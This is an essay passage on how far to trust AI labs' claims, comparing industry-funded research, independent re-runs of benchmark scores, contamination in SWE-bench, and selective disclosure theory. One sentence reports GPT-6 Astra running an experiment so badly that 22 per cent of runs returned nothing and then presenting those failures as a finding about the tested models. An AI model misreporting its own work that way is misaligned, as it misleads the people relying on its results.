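Companies also fund research that universities publish under their own names. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) examined 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. It used VADER, a program that scores text by its positive and negative words, to rate 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources. Centres heavily funded by fossil fuel companies wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy, and as positively about gas as the gas industry's own associations did. The other centres wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas. Only 23 per cent of the reports from three leading centres, at MIT, Columbia and Stanford, acknowledged a source of funding.

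Columbia's centre has disputed the result. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, point out that VADER rates the mood of a whole sentence, not the attitude it expresses to gas. It gave a strongly positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They also found that about a third of the 1,556 passages about gas from Columbia's reports were fragments of tables, headings and footnotes rather than proper sentences. VADER rated 68 per cent of the passages positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT to rate only the attitude to gas, it rated 24 per cent positive and 65 per cent neutral.

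Bordoff and Heal also object that Columbia's centre writes about markets and geopolitics, while many of the comparison centres study climate and sustainability. In their *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), they add that the centres with less fossil fuel money were more favourable towards oil, which earns most oil and gas companies far more than gas does.

Bordoff works at one of the centres that Almond and colleagues criticise, so readers have the same reason to be wary of the reply as of the reports. But the reply's arguments are easy to check, and the ones about the program are convincing. They do not settle the matter, because Bordoff and Heal ran ChatGPT only on Columbia's text. VADER's mistakes could explain a difference between centres only if they favoured gas more at some centres than at others. A difference in subject matter might cause that, but nobody can tell whether it did from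 one centre's reports. Almond and colleagues' study also has no outside standard of truth like the FDA's verdicts, so readers cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from it. Few other studies could fill the gap. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* reports that six researchers went through thousands of articles about industry funding and found that only a handful concerned oil and gas.

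### How doctors treat a company's trial

Readers may discount industry-funded research too much as well as too little. In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs, randomly varying how rigorous each trial was and what the summary disclosed about its funding. The doctors noticed the differences in rigour and were more willing to prescribe a drug that had passed a more rigorous trial. But they had less confidence in a trial if a company had paid for it, however rigorous the trial was. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the results, funding from the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, made them most willing to change what they prescribed, out of the three kinds of disclosure.

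This worried the researchers, who thought that a trial's methods should affect whether doctors believe it more than its funding does (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) sided with the doctors. The same article mentions that the participants knew the trials were imaginary and that the study was about funding disclosures, so some may have been more suspicious than they would be in their own practice.

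The doctors believed the company trials less, which is reasonable even for a rigorous trial, because a doctor cannot tell from one trial's rigour whether the company ran four others that failed or chose a weak competitor for comparison. The doctors also rated the company trials as less rigorous, although the summaries described the same methods. Lundh and colleagues' comparison does not support that rating, since company trials did as well as others on the standard checks and better on blinding. A doctor who marks down the methods because of the sponsor, and then marks down the result because of both, counts the sponsor twice.

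### Which industry do AI labs resemble?

People who trust the labs can point out that tobacco firms denied the harm their products did, whereas AI companies publish warnings about theirs. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the general public because of capabilities it said the model had. People can dispute how much such a warning hurts a lab, but tobacco companies in 1980 did not behave this way.

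Customers can also check an AI system more easily than a medicine. A patient who feels better after a month on an antidepressant can't know whether they would have recovered on a placebo, which is why doctors need large trials to detect a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. A programmer can ask a new model to fix a bug and see within minutes whether it succeeded. If a lab greatly exaggerated its model's everyday abilities, many customers would soon notice and be annoyed.

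This protection covers only what customers can see for themselves. Anyone can taste a fruit drink as soon as it goes on sale, but they can't judge its effect on their health, and research on those effects shows the same pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a study by Lesser and colleagues of research on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and juice. None of the 16 experiments funded by industry alone reached an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others. Users of an AI model can likewise judge how well it helps with their own work, but this tells them little about whether it has doubled the speed of research inside the lab, or whether AGI is nearer.

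The FDA's list of trials gives sceptics a strong argument. Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials only because companies had told the regulator about them in advance. AI labs have no general duty to register a benchmark test before running it, so outsiders can't count the disappointing runs behind a published score. This makes the labs' results harder to check than those for the older antidepressants, which at least reached the regulator. Registration alone doesn't guarantee that results are reported, however. Turner and colleagues report that the American government had left more than $5 billion in fines for missing trial results uncollected.

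The best comparison depends on whether a reader is judging a lab's test scores or its timeline forecasts. A score is like a drug trial result, because both come from a defined test. Trials of the older antidepressants seem a fairer guide to scores than trials of the newer ones, because labs' tests aren't registered in advance. A timeline forecast is more like a review of the evidence on passive smoking or a report on the future of natural gas. The author has to select and interpret many pieces of evidence, and no single test can show that the conclusion is wrong. A good record on scores is therefore not enough reason to trust a lab's forecasts, though this doesn't make the labs as untrustworthy as the tobacco industry.

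Reasonable people can still choose differently, and the choice has large effects. In Henderson and Gebharter's model, a source's reliability ρ is how often it says "yes" when the claim is true minus how often it says "yes" when the claim is false. The table applies this to the three records with usable counts, for a reader who gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true before hearing from the source.

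| Comparison | "Yes" when true | "Yes" when false | Likelihood ratio | Trust (ρ) | Belief after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer antidepressants | 100% | 13% | 7.5 | 87% | 65% |
| Older antidepressants | 97% | 31% | 3.2 | 67% | 44% |
| Tobacco-linked reviews | at most 100% | 94% | at most 1.07 | at most 6% | at most 21% |

Two forecasters could therefore start with 87 per cent and 6 per cent trust in the same lab, even if they held the same view of AI and had never looked at the lab's work. After one announcement, their confidence in the lab's claim would differ by 44 percentage points. Neither would have become less confident in it, because none of these industries has a record bad enough to justify that. Their views would move in opposite directions only if a critic replied and the second forecaster trusted the critic more than the lab.

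Notorious industries are also likely to be over-represented in such comparisons, since researchers have most reason to study industries they already suspect. The mixed results from surgery attract less attention than the tobacco figures. Because the choice of industry is so open, forecasters who would like AGI to be near or far off can pick one whose figures support their preference and sincerely call those figures a base rate.

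A forecaster who isn't sure which industry is the right comparison can average the rates at which each says "yes", weighting them by how likely each comparison is to be right. If a lab is equally likely to behave like the makers of the newer antidepressants or like the tobacco-linked authors, it would say "yes" to at most 100 per cent of true claims and to 53 per cent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then at most about 1.9, which would raise a 20 per cent belief to 32 per cent. If the tobacco comparison has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the ratio is at most about 1.2, which would raise the belief to only 23 per cent.

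## Do labs' reported scores hold up when others run the tests?

Although AI benchmarks have no equivalent of the FDA's file of drug trials, anyone who pays for access to a model on sale can give it the same questions and check its score against the one its developer published.

### One science test, eight developers

The evaluation group Epoch AI compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with the scores from its own tests. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, considering only models released between 2023 and 2025.

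| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
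| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

The standard error measures how far chance is likely to have moved Epoch's score from the true one. For each model, Epoch ran a z-test, dividing the gap between the lab's score and its own by the standard error to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Epoch counted a gap as significant only if this frequency, the p-value, was below 0.05. No gap came close to significance, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

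The developers' scores also put the eight models in the same order as Epoch's did, so a buyer who knew only the developers' numbers would have ranked the models correctly.

### What the comparison could have missed

The standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so a reported score had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Smaller exaggerations would usually have gone undetected. If all eight developers had added two points to their scores, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that none of the gaps was significant.

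Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the eight averaged 0.7 points higher. Mistral hadn't published a score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average gap was 1.1 points. If developers' scores were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of seven would be higher about one time in 16, so this is weak evidence that developers slightly exaggerate their scores. Given Epoch's standard errors, the true average gap could be anywhere from about −1 to 3 points.

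Those errors probably overstate the uncertainty. An error of two or three points is roughly right if GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are treated as a random sample from a much larger pool. But the developers and Epoch used the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. Comparing the answers question by question would remove much of this noise and could reveal exaggerations of a point or two.

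The table covers only one model per developer, so it also leaves out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic later released a better model. Anthropic reported that this version scored 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI got an average of 55 per cent over 16 runs, with an error of 3 points. The ten-point gap would easily have been significant. Epoch put the difference down to test settings but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often do not publish their prompts or the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are.

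### A wider comparison with a wider gap

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from the SPAR research fellowship programme, compared 194 pairs of scores, each pair consisting of a developer's score and an outside tester's score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95 per cent interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

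An average gap of 5.0 points is much larger than the gap in Epoch's table, but it probably doesn't describe the usual case. For 194 pairs, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. The gaps were also skewed, with a long tail of pairs in which the developer's score was far above the outside one. SPAR's *How We Built This* describes a pair only 0.2 points apart as "typical" of the average, which is wrong if the average is 5.0, though such a pair might be close to the median. In that case, a forecaster who took five points off every developer's score would correct most of them too much and the most inflated ones too little.

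The project's way of matching scores could also have created some of the gaps. Developers and testers use different names for the same model, so the project used a language model to match them. The project's own audit found 27 problems, including a bias towards "reasoning" versions of models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If the project compared a developer's score for a reasoning version with an outsider's score for a faster one, the developer would seem to have exaggerated.

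Most scores could not be compared, because only 15 of more than 400 benchmarks had enough results from both labs and outside testers (Donahue, 2026, *About This Project*). *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes marking a score as "first-party-only" when every report of it comes from the developer, which would at least show readers which scores nobody else has reproduced.

A lower score from an outsider doesn't prove that the developer exaggerated. Epoch AI found that popular testing programs use different instructions and temperatures even for a simple multiple-choice exam. When it varied these for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, the average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, though the test had so few questions that the difference could have been chance. The choice of hosting service can matter far more. The Decoder reports that Epoch tested the Chinese model GLM-4.6 through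 15 services, and scores ranged from under 40 per cent on the worst to about 80 on the best. Some services cut answers short or passed on the wrong settings.

For the newest models, outside testers more often rank models against each other than try to reproduce a developer's exact score. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* cites OpenAI's figures of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Claude Fable 5.1 first on its two main indices. Both results can be true, because OSWorld 2.0 covers one type of task and the indices combine many, but they don't show whether the 72.6 per cent figure was accurate.

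### What happened with o3 and Llama 4

In December 2024 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that the company's unreleased model o3 could score over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI released o3 the following April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own results on 18 April, giving the released model a score of about 10 per cent.

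Chen had said the higher score required aggressive use of computing power while the model was answering. Epoch concluded that OpenAI had tested a version with more computing power than the one it released. Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software or a different selection of problems, since Epoch's test had 290 problems and an earlier version had 180. The news site BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

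The discrepancy therefore came from test settings and a different version of the model, and there is no sign that OpenAI invented the 25 per cent. But anyone who took it as a forecast of what they could buy would have expected two and a half times the score that Epoch measured. (OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, as Our World in Data notes.)

Meta's Llama 4 raised a similar problem in the same month, again because of a different model version. Meta promoted benchmark results, including a place on a public leaderboard, for a different version from the one it gave developers. BusinessGhana reports that Meta admitted this. The score may have been accurate for the version that earned it, but it was a poor guide to the version developers could use, and publishing it with the release made the two easy to confuse.

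This is a more serious fault than a badly chosen temperature, because Meta decided which version to enter, but it isn't evidence that Meta made up results. When Epoch tested the released Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond, Meta's reported score was 2.8 points higher than Epoch's. That was the largest gap in a developer's favour in the table, but it was well within the range of chance.

In both cases, forecasters should ask which version the company tested and how much computing power it used. With o3, they also needed to decide which version mattered to them. The expensive version may have been the better guide to what AI would be able to do in two years, because computing gets cheaper, but Epoch's 10 per cent was the relevant figure for predicting how much work the product would take over that summer.

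### Flawed questions and remembered answers

An accurate score can still measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. For each one, the AI has to change the code to pass tests that the AI can't see. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers checked 1,699 candidate problems, and AI developers soon began quoting their scores on it in announcements.

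In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Some hidden tests rejected correct code because it didn't match details of the original programmer's solution. In one case, the code had to contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

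These flaws make models look worse than they are. The 59.4 per cent amounts to 82 problems, and a model that failed all of them but solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, roughly three points above the best published score of 80.9 per cent.

Models look better than they are when their training data includes a test's questions or answers, a problem called contamination. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

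GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Over the previous six months, the best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, a gain of 30 problems. Remembered answers on that scale could account for the whole gain, though earlier models may have solved some of the same 31 problems. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful progress in real software development.

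An independent test would not have exposed this contamination. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed new results because the benchmark's maintainers had run the models themselves. Independent runs are a good check on whether developers report their scores accurately. But a model that has memorised an answer will give it to an independent tester too, so contamination can inflate the developer's score and the independent one equally.

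OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder coding benchmark. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

By then the best pass rate on those 731 tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent, or 587 tasks. Even if a model with that score passed every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 that the first review considered broken, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Others have unstated requirements that models may have guessed or remembered, though OpenAI found contamination to be much rarer than in the older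 benchmark. The published pass rate could therefore be correct and still include dozens of passes that are weak evidence of the model's skill.

Other popular tests also contain mistakes. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study that gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and found 63 whose official answer was wrong. That is about 1 per cent of the questions, which matters when leading models' scores differ by a point or less. Stanford HAI describes a benchmark that marked "$5.00" wrong because the official answer was "$5". In another of its examples, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest among competing models to second place after researchers corrected the questions.

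*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks and argues that people trust benchmarks too much. Epoch now grades benchmarks as well as models. In one batch in October 2026, Epoch reported that it could verify one benchmark, found flaws in three and had too little information to judge four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). These eight cannot represent all benchmarks, but the results give a forecaster reason to check the test before arguing about the company's honesty.

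### From test scores to real work

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from even a sound test, as happened with FrontierMath. When OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25 per cent, many people expected the model to excel at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by a former competitor, checked that expectation against o3-mini, a smaller model with a similar FrontierMath score when it could run Python code. It found that o3-mini could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. AI has since become far better at mathematics.

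To see how well models do ordinary office work, Epoch gave six of them 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing a chart and planning a research project. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

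Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a colleague had submitted it, so a 65 per cent score does not mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. But the average understates what AI can do, because Epoch removed a simple charting task after Fable 5.1 became good enough to do it in the office.

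*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, which tested the models' successors. None of the six models reached Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

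Two models with the same index score can differ a great deal at a particular job, partly because an index averages over different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject for the previous generation of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

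Epoch's tasks cannot show which model is better in general either. They come from one research organisation, whose staff judged the results. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but found it weak at software engineering. Performance at research and programming matters to a forecaster who expects AI to automate AI research, but not to a law firm.

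OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Epoch's result shows how little a reader can infer from that phrase. On this evidence, an employer who read it as a promise that the model could replace a researcher would be mistaken. The result does not directly refute OpenAI's claim, because "industry standards" could mean many things and Epoch's are only one organisation's.

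AI systems still score low on real work, but their scores are rising. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI completes a paid freelance project as well as a professional did. When the index was new, the best system managed 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. People who expect AGI soon can cite this sixfold increase in the top score, but the best system still fails 84 per cent of projects, which others can cite as a reason to doubt that benchmark scores translate into useful work.

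### Which of the three claims to trust

The evidence supports trusting a major lab's reported score to within a few points if the lab states which model it tested and how. The main exceptions came from unusual settings or from versions that customers could not use, and a careful reader can look for both. As with Anthropic's staff surveys, a constant exaggeration would not affect the trend, but contamination would distort it if newer models had seen more of the test than older ones.

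This evidence justifies trusting reported scores, but not claims about capability. OpenAI and Epoch could agree exactly on a model's SWE-bench Verified score without knowing how well it would handle a new bug. The tests of real work don't justify assuming that the capability is absent either, since models met much of Epoch's standard and already do one of Epoch's routine tasks.

Confirming a lab's score may do little to a timeline forecast, because the forecast depends on the capability that the score is meant to measure. In the earlier example, a lab's announcement raised the forecast probability of AGI by 2030 only from 20 to 23 per cent, because a good score might have misled the lab's own staff about the model's capability. Suppose an outside group repeats the test and gets the same score. If the score would have been accurate whether or not the model had the capability, the forecaster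 learns nothing new about it, and the forecast stays at 23 per cent.

The forecaster would learn more from a test of real work. Suppose the model would pass such a test 80 per cent of the time if it had the capability and 10 per cent of the time if it did not. A pass would raise the forecast from 23 per cent to 31 per cent, close to the 33 per cent the forecaster would reach after seeing the capability first-hand. A failure would lower it to 16 per cent, below its level before the announcement, even though the lab had reported its score correctly.

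## How can an accurate report still count against a lab?

Readers who accept a lab's score as accurate still have to ask why the lab chose to publish that score. They may suspect selective disclosure, which means publishing accurate results while leaving out the less favourable ones. A reader who suspects this may lower a forecast because of a score that nobody disputes. Two economists worked out the logic in 1981, using the example of sellers who know more about their goods than their customers do.

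### Why silence should be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may reveal as much or as little as he likes but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by promising seven. If he leaves the label blank, they should conclude that the box is empty. Because buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number.

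This works only for claims that somebody can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. Similarly, a score on a public benchmark can be checked, but an executive's remark that a model is a leap towards AGI is too vague.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can hide data about a product but can't falsify it. If the buyer can tell when data is being hidden, the salesman ends up revealing everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few results. The salesman then shows his best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A launch post with room for ten benchmarks resembles this case. After allowing for differences in difficulty, a reader should treat the weakest score in the table as an upper limit on the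 missing scores.

### When silence means little

In practice, many firms stay silent without customers assuming the worst. Restaurants, for example, usually didn't show diners their hygiene reports until regulators made them. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the conditions the theory needs, including that disclosure costs nothing, firms know their own quality, quality runs along a single scale, and customers draw the right conclusion from silence.

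Outsiders often can't tell whether an AI lab has a result to hide. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, study investors who can't tell whether silent managers have bad news or no news. In their model, managers publish good news and keep bad news to themselves.

Suppose a model's score on some test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and readers think there is a 50 per cent chance that the lab has run the test. In equilibrium, the lab publishes any score above about 41 and hides the rest. Readers who see no score should expect about 41, the average over labs that never ran the test and labs that did badly. That is only nine points below the 50 they would have expected before the lab had a chance to publish. If readers were 90 per cent sure that the lab had run the test, they should expect only 24 when they see no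 score. Readers should therefore worry much more about a missing score on a famous benchmark than on an obscure one, because the lab is more likely to have run it. They have to guess which tests a lab ran, since AI has nothing like the FDA's list of drug trials.

People also tend to be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which a sender held private information and could choose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and these predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

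Forecasters seldom get that kind of feedback about labs, because a withheld score usually stays withheld. If they resemble the receivers in the game, they are more likely to overrate a lab that leaves things out than to judge it too harshly. The game can't show whether professional forecasters make the same mistake.

### Faint praise

Readers can also infer something from what a favourable report omits. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) consider a reference that recommends a student for a mathematics degree by praising his punctuality. Punctuality is a good quality, yet the reference lowers the reader's opinion of him, because a teacher who thought he was good at mathematics would have said so.

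Their account treats the missing statement as evidence. Let h be the hypothesis that the student is a good mathematician and n the event that the referee doesn't mention his mathematics. Silence counts against the student whenever

P(n given h) < P(n given not-h)

For example, a teacher might stay silent about a student's mathematics 10 per cent of the time if the student is good at it and 70 per cent of the time if he isn't. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.14, which outweighs the small credit for punctuality. A tutor who barely knows the student would be about equally likely to stay silent in both cases, so the tutor's silence isn't evidence either way. The effect therefore requires a source who knows the answer and would like to give good news. A later version, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), calls this an inference from "critical missing evidence".

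Harris and colleagues tested the idea on 95 Cardiff University students, who rated an applicant before and after reading a reference. Ratings fell when his mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, but did not reliably change when the same words came from a tutor who met him once a term. Ratings rose when the teacher first praised his mathematical ability. Participants also estimated how likely the referee was to stay silent in each case. Most readers of the tutor's reference gave estimates that should have lowered their opinion at least slightly, so the formula doesn't fully explain why the two groups differed.

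A second experiment comes closer to a lab choosing which results to publish. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more than five inches. One contestant, known to be arguing for "longer", could show them a single stick. Another argued for "shorter", and the two took turns going first. A six-inch stick is longer than five inches, so at face value it supports "longer". But if it is the longest of the five, and every length was equally likely, the other four average about 3.5 inches and all five average only about 4.

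Before judging, participants said which stick they expected a contestant to show. The 485 people who expected the strongest stick took weak evidence as evidence against the contestant's side. Their average belief in that side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, compared with 50.1 among the other 238. The contestants couldn't lie, so the people whose belief fell had not doubted the length of the stick. However, Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations at random, and they concede that the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attention.

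### Two readers of the same score

Suppose a lab publishes a score of 85 on a difficult benchmark, and Nina and Omar both believe it. Each has a view of what the lab could probably have published if progress towards AGI were fast, and what it could probably have published if progress were slow.

| Published score | Nina: if fast | Nina: if slow | Nina's ratio | Omar: if fast | Omar: if slow | Omar's ratio |
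|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above 85 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.0 |
| About 85 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| Well below 85 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Nina thinks a score of about 85 is twice as likely if progress is slow, because if it were fast the lab would probably have had a better result to report. If she starts out 30 per cent confident that progress is fast, the score lowers her confidence to 18 per cent. Omar thinks fast progress would have produced a score of about 85 by now and slow progress would usually have produced a lower one. If he starts at 50 per cent, he rises to 71 per cent. The announcement moves them further apart, although they agree that the score is accurate and that a higher one would have been better evidence of fast progress.

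In the earlier models with a single report, one reader had to think the lab was more likely to make a claim if it was false. Nina doesn't think that about the score, but it still lowers her confidence in the timeline claim because she sees 85 as the best the lab could manage. Part of that drop may be disappointment, which she would also have felt if a university had run the test. The rest depends on her belief that the lab chose what to publish.

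Suppose each test a lab runs gives a high, middling or low result, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 under fast progress and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under slow progress. If the lab ran one test and published a middling result, the likelihood ratio of fast to slow progress is 1.3, which is mild evidence for fast progress. If it ran two independent tests and published the better result, a middling result has a ratio of 0.7 and is evidence against fast progress. If it published the best of five, the ratio is 0.15. A high result favors fast progress in all three cases, though its ratio falls from 4 with one test to 2.3 with five. Two readers can therefore update in opposite directions on the same middling result just because they disagree about how many results the lab had to choose from.

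This kind of reasoning is easy to abuse, because almost any score can seem disappointing afterwards, but coherence limits the abuse. By her own figures, Nina must go from 30 per cent to 74 per cent if the lab publishes a score well above 85. Someone who would dismiss that score as hype too is not updating on the evidence. Believers can make the matching mistake if they raise their forecasts for each strong benchmark in an announcement but never lower them when a lab stops reporting one.

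### Benchmarks, attempts and versions

Labs often drop benchmarks between releases. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no scores are reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models do best. Several leading models had already passed 90 on MMLU, so it could no longer separate them. Leaving it out is therefore almost no evidence that Opus 5 did badly on it. The study warns that developers may also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

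Leaving out an easy test can suggest strength. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that if an audience already has some information of its own, the weakest people who meet an easy standard gain most from advertising it. The paper found that at universities with doctoral programmes, only 6 of 128 economists with doctorates used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their voicemail greetings, compared with 33 of 121 elsewhere. Similarly, a lab that still led its announcement with an easy test such as MMLU might look as if it had nothing better. Avoiding that impression is a weaker excuse when a lab drops a hard test on which its rivals are still improving.

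A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem in one attempt. If it makes eight independent attempts and a problem counts as solved when any of them is right, it will score about 94 per cent. Both scores are accurate. Real gains are smaller, because models tend to fail the same problems repeatedly. According to the blog post *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, most published scores come without the cost or the time taken, which matters especially when a model does a lot of computing in parallel. If a lab publishes only the many-attempt score, a reader can fairly suspect that the single-attempt score is less impressive. Anthropic avoided this suspicion over Mythos Preview's CyberGym score by stating that the model had one attempt at each task.

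A lab can also choose which version of a model to test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that Meta had tuned its leaderboard version of Llama 4 for conversational style. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. "Fudged" could mean something worse, but LeCun describes selecting models by benchmark. If a lab put scores selected this way in one table, each could be accurate even though no single model had achieved them all. A forecaster who took the table to describe one system would overrate that system.

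These cases don't show how much selection distorts the overall picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a statistical study that puts many models and benchmarks on one scale, looked for signs of it. The researchers separated benchmarks on which a leading lab had published a score from those on which none had. They estimated each model's ability from each group, then compared the difference between the two estimates with the differences produced by random splits. They found no statistically significant evidence that labs were optimising for particular benchmarks or reporting scores strategically, which gives people who trust the labs some reassurance. But because a single published score put a benchmark in the first group, the test could easily miss a lab that reported a benchmark in good years and dropped it in bad ones.

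### Would a lab show a better model if it had one?

Sceptics about short timelines often argue that if the labs had something much better, they would show it. This is Grossman's reasoning applied to whole models. The argument is stronger because labs compete for investors, customers and staff, and can easily publish a benchmark score without revealing much about how a model works.

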